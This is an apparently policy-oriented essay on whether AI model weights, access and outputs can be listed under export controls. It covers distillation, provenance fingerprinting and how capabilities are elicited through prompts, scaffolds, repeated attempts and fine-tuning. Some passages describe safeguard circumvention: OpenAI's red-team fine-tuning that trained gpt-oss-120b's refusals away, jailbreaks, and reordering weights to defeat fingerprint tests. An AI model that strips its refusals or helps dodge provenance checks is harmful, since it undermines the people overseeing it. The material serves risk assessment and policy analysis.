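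Cryptographers designed the hash function so that changing one bit of a file flips, on average, about half of the hash's 256 bits. That makes tampering visible, but it also makes a hash a poor description of a model. In a model with 70 billion weights, changing the last binary digit of any one weight produces a new hash and almost certainly no noticeable difference in behaviour. There are 70 billion ways to do this by changing a single weight. Saving the same numbers in another file format changes the hash too. An engineer can also reorder the units inside a network's layers, along with their connections, which moves most of the numbers to new places without changing what the network computes. Registry numbers for chemicals have a similar weakness, because a listed ingredient and its salt have different numbers, but a chemist has to run a reaction to make the salt.

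Whoever drafts the entry must decide which compressed copies of a model it covers. Developers compress a model mainly by rounding its weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy usually works nearly as well and goes by the same name, so an entry that left it out would be useless. At one or two bits per weight, however, the model may lose much of what made it worth listing.

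A fine-tuned model may be better than the original at one task and worse at another. Engineers often store the changes to the weights in a separate add-on file, which can be less than a hundredth of the size of the original model. A recipient who already has the original needs only the add-on. If the original is an open-weight model that anyone can download, only the add-on crosses the border. The add-on does nothing by itself, and it is unclear whether the listed item is the add-on, the combined model or neither.

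The simplest way to merge two models is to average them, weight by weight:

new weight = s × (weight in model A) + (1 − s) × (weight in model B)

Here s is A's share, between 0 and 1. The method generally works only if A and B descend from the same original model. If A is on the list and B is not, lowering s from 1 to 0 gradually turns a listed model into an unlisted one, with no step at which one becomes the other. Under American law, a foreign-made product generally escapes the regulations if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. (Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on chips in data centres has no such exemption.) Officials could also set a maximum share for merged models, but that share is a poor measure of the merged model's abilities. A merger with s at 0.3 might keep nearly all of A's skill at breaking codes, or hardly any.

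A distilled model need not share any weights with the original. In distillation, someone sends many questions to a trained model, the teacher, and uses the answers to train another model, the student. The student can have a different architecture and be much smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the teacher's help. One student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics contest, against 79.8% for a teacher some twenty times larger. Part of that score reflects what the student could already do, but it is a good result for a transfer that consisted entirely of text.

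Whether two models count as the same item depends on the purpose of the comparison. A fine-tuned copy of a listed model is still its descendant, even if the developer has removed all knowledge of nerve agents. A student model that learned the same chemistry from the listed model's answers is a new model by any test of the file, although it may be much closer than the copy to the listed model in the ability that worried the government.

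### Recognising a derived model

Researchers have made progress in identifying whether one model descends from another. They look for a fingerprint, a feature that survives when someone alters the weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models are related. Training starts from random numbers, so the units in each layer end up in an arbitrary order, which a descendant inherits. The test compares two models unit by unit, then shuffles one model's units many times and repeats the comparison. If the models are unrelated, the true order should match no better than a shuffled one, so the tester can choose the rate of false alarms in advance. Across all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test identified every related pair, including heavily fine-tuned ones.

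Someone can defeat that version by deliberately reordering the units. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches corresponding units, so it also works when a model has been disguised or its architecture has changed, but it lacks an exact false-alarm rate. It detected that Meta had started one of its small Llama models from a cut-down larger one. Both tests need the weights of both models, which a developer or a government laboratory might have but a customs officer would not.

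In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another using only the models' responses to prompts. They compare how often the two models continue the same prompts in the same way, using unrelated models as a baseline. On more than 600 models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

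A positive result from such a test would be less reliable at a border, where descendants of a listed model would be rare. Suppose exporters send out 10,000 models a year, 20 of which descend from a listed one, and the test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 17 of the 20, but also flag about 100 unrelated models. That many false positives would be tolerable for choosing which exporters to audit, but not for deciding whether someone has committed a crime.

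Even a perfect fingerprint would show only where a model came from. Origin is worth knowing, as it is for select agents, but it does not help with distillation, because a student model that started from its own random weights counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition, however much it learned from its teacher.

### Distillation at scale

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily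 reach, so most of the accounts could have looked normal by volume.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) adds that the practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The public evidence doesn't settle this, because counts of exchanges show that someone was collecting answers but don't measure how much the model trained on them improved.

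Congress has so far treated distillation as a computer security issue. A bill from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance against it. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a sponsor's complaint that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards theft over innovation. A control list would be an awkward tool here. An entry that covered every model trained on a listed model's answers would include many harmless ones, since people post such answers all over the internet and other developers then train on them. But if the entry left those models out, one of them could carry the ability abroad without the listed model being exported.

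### Weights, access and outputs

A developer can share a model's weights, let someone use the model remotely, or deliver a single output. American law treats these differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But when a developer runs the model on its own servers, customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly affect the developer's staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

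Export rules affect staff because an export need not cross a border. The regulation, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. It also covers the "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer on a work visa reads controlled blueprints in San Francisco, the employer has exported them to France.

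Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Sharing a password or key that causes such a release requires the same permission as the release itself. A foreign employee who can open the file of weights has therefore probably received an export, but it is much less clear that a customer who types a question into a chat window has.

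### The cloud opinions and the Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau has answered a similar question about cloud computing several times. BIS (2009) told a company that the regulations do not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, unpublished manuals or technical help could count as technology, and a provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

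The company also asked who exports the results when a customer computes something on rented machines. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. A customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, so the transaction ordinarily has no exporter.

In 2011 the Bureau applied this reasoning to a provider's foreign network administrators, who might see controlled files that customers had stored. It concluded that the provider could not be making deemed exports because it was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this gets the concept backwards, because a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even without being an ordinary exporter.

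The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the case of an AI model. It concerned customers abroad who used a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the customers only sent in data and got processed data back. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain when. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that such a customer uses the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive.

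These opinions only partly fit AI models. The customers in the 2009 case ran their own applications, which the provider could not see. An AI developer supplies the program, can usually read the customer's question, and sends back an answer that comes largely from its own model. It still seems right that no software has moved, but the conclusion that the provider has no responsibility for what the customer takes away is weaker here, and the Bureau's 2014 remark about technology left that question open.

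The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying statute. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that it would let the Bureau regulate remote access to items, as well as exports and transfers, and issue licences and penalties for it. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gave as a reason that current law does not explicitly address remote access. The House of Representatives passed its bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate banking committee. On 30 July Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress, and it has apparently not become law since.

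Both versions are mainly a response to Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for that purpose. The Act would give the Bureau power over remote access to items already subject to the regulations, so officials would still have to specify which models they meant.

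The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress, through its November 2026 end-use control on data centres. The Bureau explains that the control also applies to a data centre that starts serving large Chinese customers after it has received its chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that this narrows the old position on cloud services considerably but does not overturn it. The Bureau can use this method because chips have to be shipped to the data centre at some point, whereas customers of a closed-weight model may never receive a shipment.

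### Is access to a model an export?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated foreign access to two Anthropic models as an export by requiring a licence for it. A sensible argument for this is that a foreign user with an account gets most of the benefit of having the model without having to run it, so controlling only the weights leaves the easier route open. Distillation strengthens the argument, because a user with enough access can use the model's outputs to train something close to a copy.

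But the view has serious problems as a reading of the existing regulations, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main ones. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what technology the developer has revealed. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The law also already addresses a case similar to distillation. Programmers can, with a lot of effort, reverse engineer source code from object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export.

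That last comparison is weaker than it seems, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so the exclusion helps an engineer in San Francisco but not a customer in Shanghai. The customer's case depends on whether the developer has sent an item out of the country, and the 2014 answer, that the program stayed on the server, addresses that better.

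Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that industry has relied on the three opinions, which remain on the Bureau's website, and that Congress would have little reason to debate a new power over remote access if the Bureau already had it. The debate in Congress is weak evidence at most, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. The firm also mentions that the regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters cannot have had today's AI models in mind.

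The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that developers do not normally ask for users' nationality, that a cheap service can disguise a user's location, and that an American can forward any answer to a friend abroad. These practical objections are correct, and they explain why Anthropic shut off access for everyone when the government told it to exclude foreigners. But the institute goes too far in claiming that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Encryption software has none. For a closed-weight model, the developer's servers are a chokepoint of a kind, but the developer has no reliable way to sort the people who connect to them.

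### Is a single answer an export?

Regulators could instead look only at a model's outputs. American regulations define controlled technology by its content, so a design for a listed radar part is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that some outputs are already controlled, and Rozenshtein also finds that reading arguable. This approach avoids the dispute about release, because the developer clearly sends the output to the user.

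Tests by the Law Reform Institute, reported in Just Security, support this. The institute worked with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. They asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, without using tricks to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one weapon category. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and they did not disclose the categories, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the results were.

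Much of what a model writes repeats public material, which the regulations don't cover. Some output may still be covered, according to an article in Just Security, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a reply to one customer is not publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question. The article points to the company that runs the model as the exporter, since it decides whom to admit and what to filter. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company might be liable even if a user tricked the model. Treating the company as the exporter is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, although the differences between a rented computer and an AI model might justify a different result.

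In practice the company could not comply. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. The same text might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model would have to work this out in seconds for each answer, using only what users claim about themselves. If the company blocked every subject related to a control list entry, it would lose much of its legitimate business in engineering and science.

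According to Harvard Law Review, a theory about outputs cannot easily justify a ban on a whole model, because the dangerous answers do not exist yet and potential access to them is not a release. Existing control lists can cover a finished answer reasonably well, because it is discrete and a competent person can compare it with an entry. The capability is the model's ability to produce that answer and an unknown number of others, and licensing the answers one at a time leaves that ability unlisted.

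### Listing the file

Someone who favours listing could reply that the matter is simpler than this. The weights of a leading model are a file that cost a great deal to make. Only a few copies exist, the owner knows where they are, and states have long experience of guarding such things.

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy it, or 11 hours if he first compressed it to 4 bits per weight, and a developer that limits and monitors outgoing data has a fair chance of noticing. A lawful exporter knows when it sends the file to someone. The abandoned American entry for model weights, 4E091, at least shows that officials can write a control on weights. An entry could name a model, include the hash of the original, and cover any model whose weights derive from it. The developer's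 records and the fingerprint tests would then serve roughly the same purpose for weights as transfer papers do for select agents.

The second and third premises of the case against listing therefore fail if they are claims about files. Weights are discrete and identifiable enough for a state to control their transfer until the developer publishes them, after which there is no transfer left to license.

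The argument that latent capabilities are hard to put on a control list is stronger if its premises are about capabilities rather than files. Listing a model's file would block its export, but would not stop someone from training another model on its answers or a customer from logging in from abroad. Officials would also need to know what a model can do to decide which files to list, and the file does not contain a description of that.

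## How prompting, tools and further training bring out latent capabilities

The fourth premise of the case against listing is that a model's capabilities are not fixed in function. Prompts, tools and further training can all bring out abilities that a model did not show when it was transferred, and prompts and tools can do so without changing its weights. Whether this rules out a list entry depends on how much these methods add, what they cost, and whether anyone can predict where the gains stop.

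### Capability as the best score within a budget

Let w be the model's weights when it changes hands, T a task with an agreed way of scoring it, and B a budget, which could be in dollars, computing time or working hours. The model's capability at the task is then:

C(w, T, B) = the maximum of S(T, w, e) over all elicitation methods e with cost(e) ≤ B

S is the model's score when someone applies method e. A method here means the whole procedure, such as a specific prompt in a specific scaffold, with twenty attempts and an afternoon of fine-tuning.

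A larger budget can never lower C, because everything possible with a smaller budget is still possible. It can raise C a great deal, so C depends on the budget as well as the weights. A claim about how good a model is at finding software flaws is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

The budget also needs a limit. A recipient with enough money to train a leading model from scratch could overwrite the weights completely, so a worthless file would have the same capability as the best one. Outside help needs a limit too, since almost any model would get full marks if the prompt contained the answer. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, ruled out outside knowledge and stronger models in their tests, so that any improvement came from the model itself and from feedback on whether it had succeeded.

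Deciding which methods to include is harder. If e covers every possible method, C is a fixed property of the weights, but nobody can calculate it. If e covers only the methods known today, testers can estimate C, but its value rises whenever someone invents a better method, even though the weights and the budget stay the same. A chip's theoretical peak speed has neither problem, because the chip's designers can calculate it from the circuit.

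*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. This distinction is reasonable for studying how models work, but it matters less for an export rule, because a recipient who can afford the training will end up with the capability either way.

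Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the elicitation budget at the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It also acknowledges that a model's score can always be improved further, so no clear boundary marks how much elicitation is enough. Officials would have to choose the budget B themselves. That alone is no reason to give up on a control-list entry, since the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime also had to choose their payload threshold of 500 kilograms.

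### Performance, tendencies and safeguards

A test score is an observed performance, the value of S for the method the tester used. Apart from luck and marking errors, it cannot be higher than C, but it can be far lower.

A model's tendency to act in a certain way is different from its capability to do so. An agent with access to a company's files might be able to delete them all but never do so unless someone told it to. Tests of tendencies look at what a model does when it has a choice, whereas capability concerns what a determined user can make it do.

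Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, reduce what users get from a model, but they do not reduce C if someone can remove them within the budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for example, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that included removing the refusals, it scored above the experts. A regulator who relied on the first result would have mistaken the refusals for a lack of ability.

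Some safeguards also stay behind when a developer hands over the weights. Filters and account rules run on the developer's own servers. Refusal training does travel with the weights, but so does the possibility of undoing it. (Users of a closed-weight model sometimes get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose.)

### The estimates of 2023

The first broad attempt to compare elicitation methods came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Because different methods help with different tasks, they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

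gain = training compute that would match the improved score ÷ training compute of the original model

Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a trained model and compared each improvement with the effect of using more computation in training. A gain of 5 means that a method improved the model as much as five times the training computation would have. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Including a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one collection of language tests, though less on others. Asking the model to work step by step gave more than 9 on many tests, but the model took about ten times as much computation to run. Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser gave more than 13 on a question-answering test and took about 0.01% of the original training computation.

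Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model.

These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results. A gain of 20 on arithmetic from adding a calculator doesn't imply the same gain on other tasks. Someone who receives a model in 2026 also can't get all of these gains again, because developers have already built many of them in. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, every leading model now reasons before it answers. More recent measurements are a better guide to how much a recipient can still improve a model.

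### Prompts and worked examples

A language model continues a text with words that fit what came before, so changing the prompt changes which words fit. Anyone who can type can do this. For example, if the prompt contains three problems with full solutions and then a fourth problem, the model is likely to continue with a solution in the same style and with the same amount of working.

Wei and colleagues tested automated prompt revision on an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. They gave the model 36 computer security puzzles from a competition for high school students. Each puzzle requires finding a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to check. Whenever the model failed, it received the record of its attempt and rewrote its own instructions for the next one.

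The model solved 58% of the puzzles on average in a single attempt with the original instructions. With rewritten instructions, its success rate rose by more than 40% relative to that baseline, for less than $36 of computing time. Some of the improvement came from having several attempts, but rewriting the prompt also did better than repeating the original prompt the same number of times. It was the most effective of the five methods Wei and colleagues compared at this budget. The puzzles were easy and few, so the result is better evidence of the method's low cost than of what it could do on a hard target.

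### Step-by-step reasoning

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more computation in total than if it answers at once, and it can build on what it has already written.

Early users got this effect by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train models to reason this way and let users decide how much. *Exstill* cites results for a small model, Qwen3 4B, which scored 41.7% on graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched off and 55.9% with it on. Many models offer a range of reasoning levels instead of just on and off. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a setting that lets users trade running cost for accuracy. According to *Exstill*, raising it from 25 to 100 increased the model's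 average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model produced about two and a half times as much output.

The gains from extra thinking vary by subject. *GIM* (2026) compared low and high thinking settings across many kinds of question and found that extra thinking helped about twice as much with puzzles and planning as with questions that depend on knowledge. Chemistry and biology were among the subjects that gained least. On this evidence, officials should worry more about the setting's effect on code-breaking than on nerve agents.

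### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold runs a model in a loop. It sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request, such as to search the web or run code. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. This makes up for some of the model's weaknesses. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write a short program to do them, and one that loses track of a task can keep notes.

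In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using general office-type tasks that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, the second had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. The difference was 14 points when Starace also counted runs that crashed because of a software fault, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The first scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffold's design may not explain the whole difference.

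Starace had registered a prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. On programming tasks, however, scaffolds do seem to matter less than they used to. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of programming problems, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) still reports a spread of 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 alone.

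The newest comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), ran three models under three scaffolds. Accuracy barely changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the others. Developers may have trained recent models so heavily on programming that any competent scaffold is enough.

The scaffold affected the cost even where accuracy stayed the same. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. A cheaper scaffold can raise a model's capability under the formal definition, because the same budget pays for more attempts.

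### Repeated attempts and a 50% threshold

Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same task can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time. In 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Suppose also that a control list covers any model with a success rate of at least 50% on such tasks. The model is far below that threshold with one attempt per task. Its success rate is 49.7% with 34 attempts and 50.7% with 35, so it is listed only if at least 35 attempts are allowed. The weights are the same in every case, so an exporter cannot classify them until the entry specifies the number of attempts.

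The attempts may not be independent, however. The figure of 2% is an average over many tasks, and it could hide large differences between them. A model might have a 4% chance on half of the tasks and no chance at all on the rest, or it might always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the others. A test with one attempt per task gives the same average in each case, but repeated attempts give very different ones:

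| Attempts per task | 2% chance on every task | 4% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | Always solves 2% of tasks, never the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |

In the middle case, the model approaches 50% but never reaches it, however often it tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts tasks into those a model practically never solves, those it solves reliably, and those in between. Repetition helps with the tasks in between.

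Dependence between attempts can also make a model more successful. If it learns from each failure, so that its chance rises from 2% to 3%, then to 4% and so on, it passes 50% on the eleventh attempt instead of the thirty-fifth. The prompt rewriting in Wei and colleagues' study works on this principle, and they point out that the usual formula for estimating success over several attempts no longer applies to it. That formula, for a task that a tester has run n times with c successes, is:

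pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and pass@k is the chance that k runs chosen at random include at least one success. If the model solved a task in 3 of 12 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%.

Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked and is free to try again. Running code or trying a password on a file shows at once whether it works, but checking a recipe for a toxin requires making the substance and testing it. As a substitute for a direct check, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. Some targets also allow few failures. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks the account after several wrong attempts, which effectively gives an attacker one chance.

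### Longer runs

A user can also use the budget for one long attempt, in which an agent keeps working and corrects its mistakes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the effect on computer security tasks. It expressed the results as a time horizon, here the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

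These runs are cheap by the standards of a government or a criminal group. In the earlier tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks, with no observed plateau.

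The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, the model would pass 50% at about 650 million tokens, which would cost hundreds of dollars per run. If the threshold for the list were 50%, the model's place on it could depend on whether the drafters had allowed for $10 or $500 of computation.

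More computation does not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The institute's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code and mathematics.

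McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total cost, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the questions and one long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath the two methods were nearly equal, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. The best use of a budget therefore differs by task and by model, so an entry that prescribed one method for all models would underrate some of them.

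### Fine-tuning

In the simplest form of fine-tuning, an engineer shows the model examples of good answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems itself, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

A small amount of training can have a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on about 1,200 problems produced. One problem cannot teach that much mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the test problems, and the training made it do so consistently.

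Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the same model in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They found 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then ran the earlier version 64 times on each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average a single try succeeded 23.5% of the time. In this case, the training mostly turned occasional successes into regular ones.

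In a related model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from the model learning to put its answer where the marking program would look for it. Longer training did add some real ability, raising the share of correct answers, however the model presented them, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Both studies used small models and mathematics, which is easy to mark, so larger models may learn more that is new to them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to distinguish bringing out what a model already has from teaching it something new.

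Different methods can also interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 33 records of its own successful attempts, and it improved on puzzles it had not seen. Training it longer on the same records made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts became less useful. The gains from separate studies therefore cannot simply be added up to estimate C.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

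In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, OpenAI tried to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, with their refusals intact, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the part of a capable attacker, who they assumed could not build such a model from scratch but had expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

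The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it separately in biology and computer security. For biology, they combined existing question sets with expert data, trained the model to use a web browser better, and gave it laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles, giving it access to a terminal and the web, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

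The training substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It did well on written questions but remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, an earlier closed-weight OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran further tests and found the two models about equal.

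In computer security, the training helped very little. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that repetition would help more, with 367 attempts per puzzle bringing the success rate to 75%. They thought attackers could feasibly make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

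OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. OpenAI then released the original model.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. Still, the study is the best evidence here against a strong version of the fourth premise. A skilled team with a large budget could not improve the model much at computer security through further training, apparently because OpenAI had already trained it extensively before release. A recipient's work therefore does not always transform a model, and for some tasks C may hardly change between a budget of a thousand dollars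 and one of a million.

### The comparison with chemical precursors

States already control items that can't be used as weapons until the recipient alters them. Thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, is on Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though anyone who wants mustard gas still has to carry out the reaction. It is therefore fair to ask why the need for elicitation should keep a model off a control list.

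The initial cost does not clearly separate AI models from chemical precursors. Elicitation can cost $36, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had millions of dollars, and a better score on school puzzles is a much smaller achievement than a working weapon. The cost of repeating the process differs more. Each new batch of poison needs more precursor because the reaction uses it up, whereas a recipient who has paid once for a fine-tuned model can keep using it and copy it for almost nothing.

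Making a nerve agent takes trained chemists and suitable equipment, and written instructions do not replace them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had both and still produced an impure product. Eliciting a capability from a model can also take expertise the first time. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data required more knowledge than a novice is likely to have. But people without that expertise can then run the resulting file, and Wallace and colleagues point out that many open-weight models are already public in versions with the refusals removed.

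The clearest difference between chemicals and general-purpose models is how much people know beforehand. Chemists put thiodiglycol on the schedule because they knew which weapon it could be used to make and by what reaction. Such knowledge is incomplete, as Syria's use of an unlisted ingredient showed, but each entry is based on a known product. A general-purpose model's possible products include anything that someone can achieve with text, code and tools. OpenAI's team had to choose biology and computer security in advance, and their results don't show what the same effort would have produced in other fields.

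As with rockets, an item can go on a control list even if what it can do depends on the recipient's work. The comparison also suggests how officials could write a workable entry. They would name a task, fix a budget and a set of permitted methods, and list any model that reaches a certain score under those conditions. That score would be as much a property of the weights as maximum range is of a rocket. The entry would cover only dangers its drafters had thought of, and it would depend on testers finding the highest score the budget allows.

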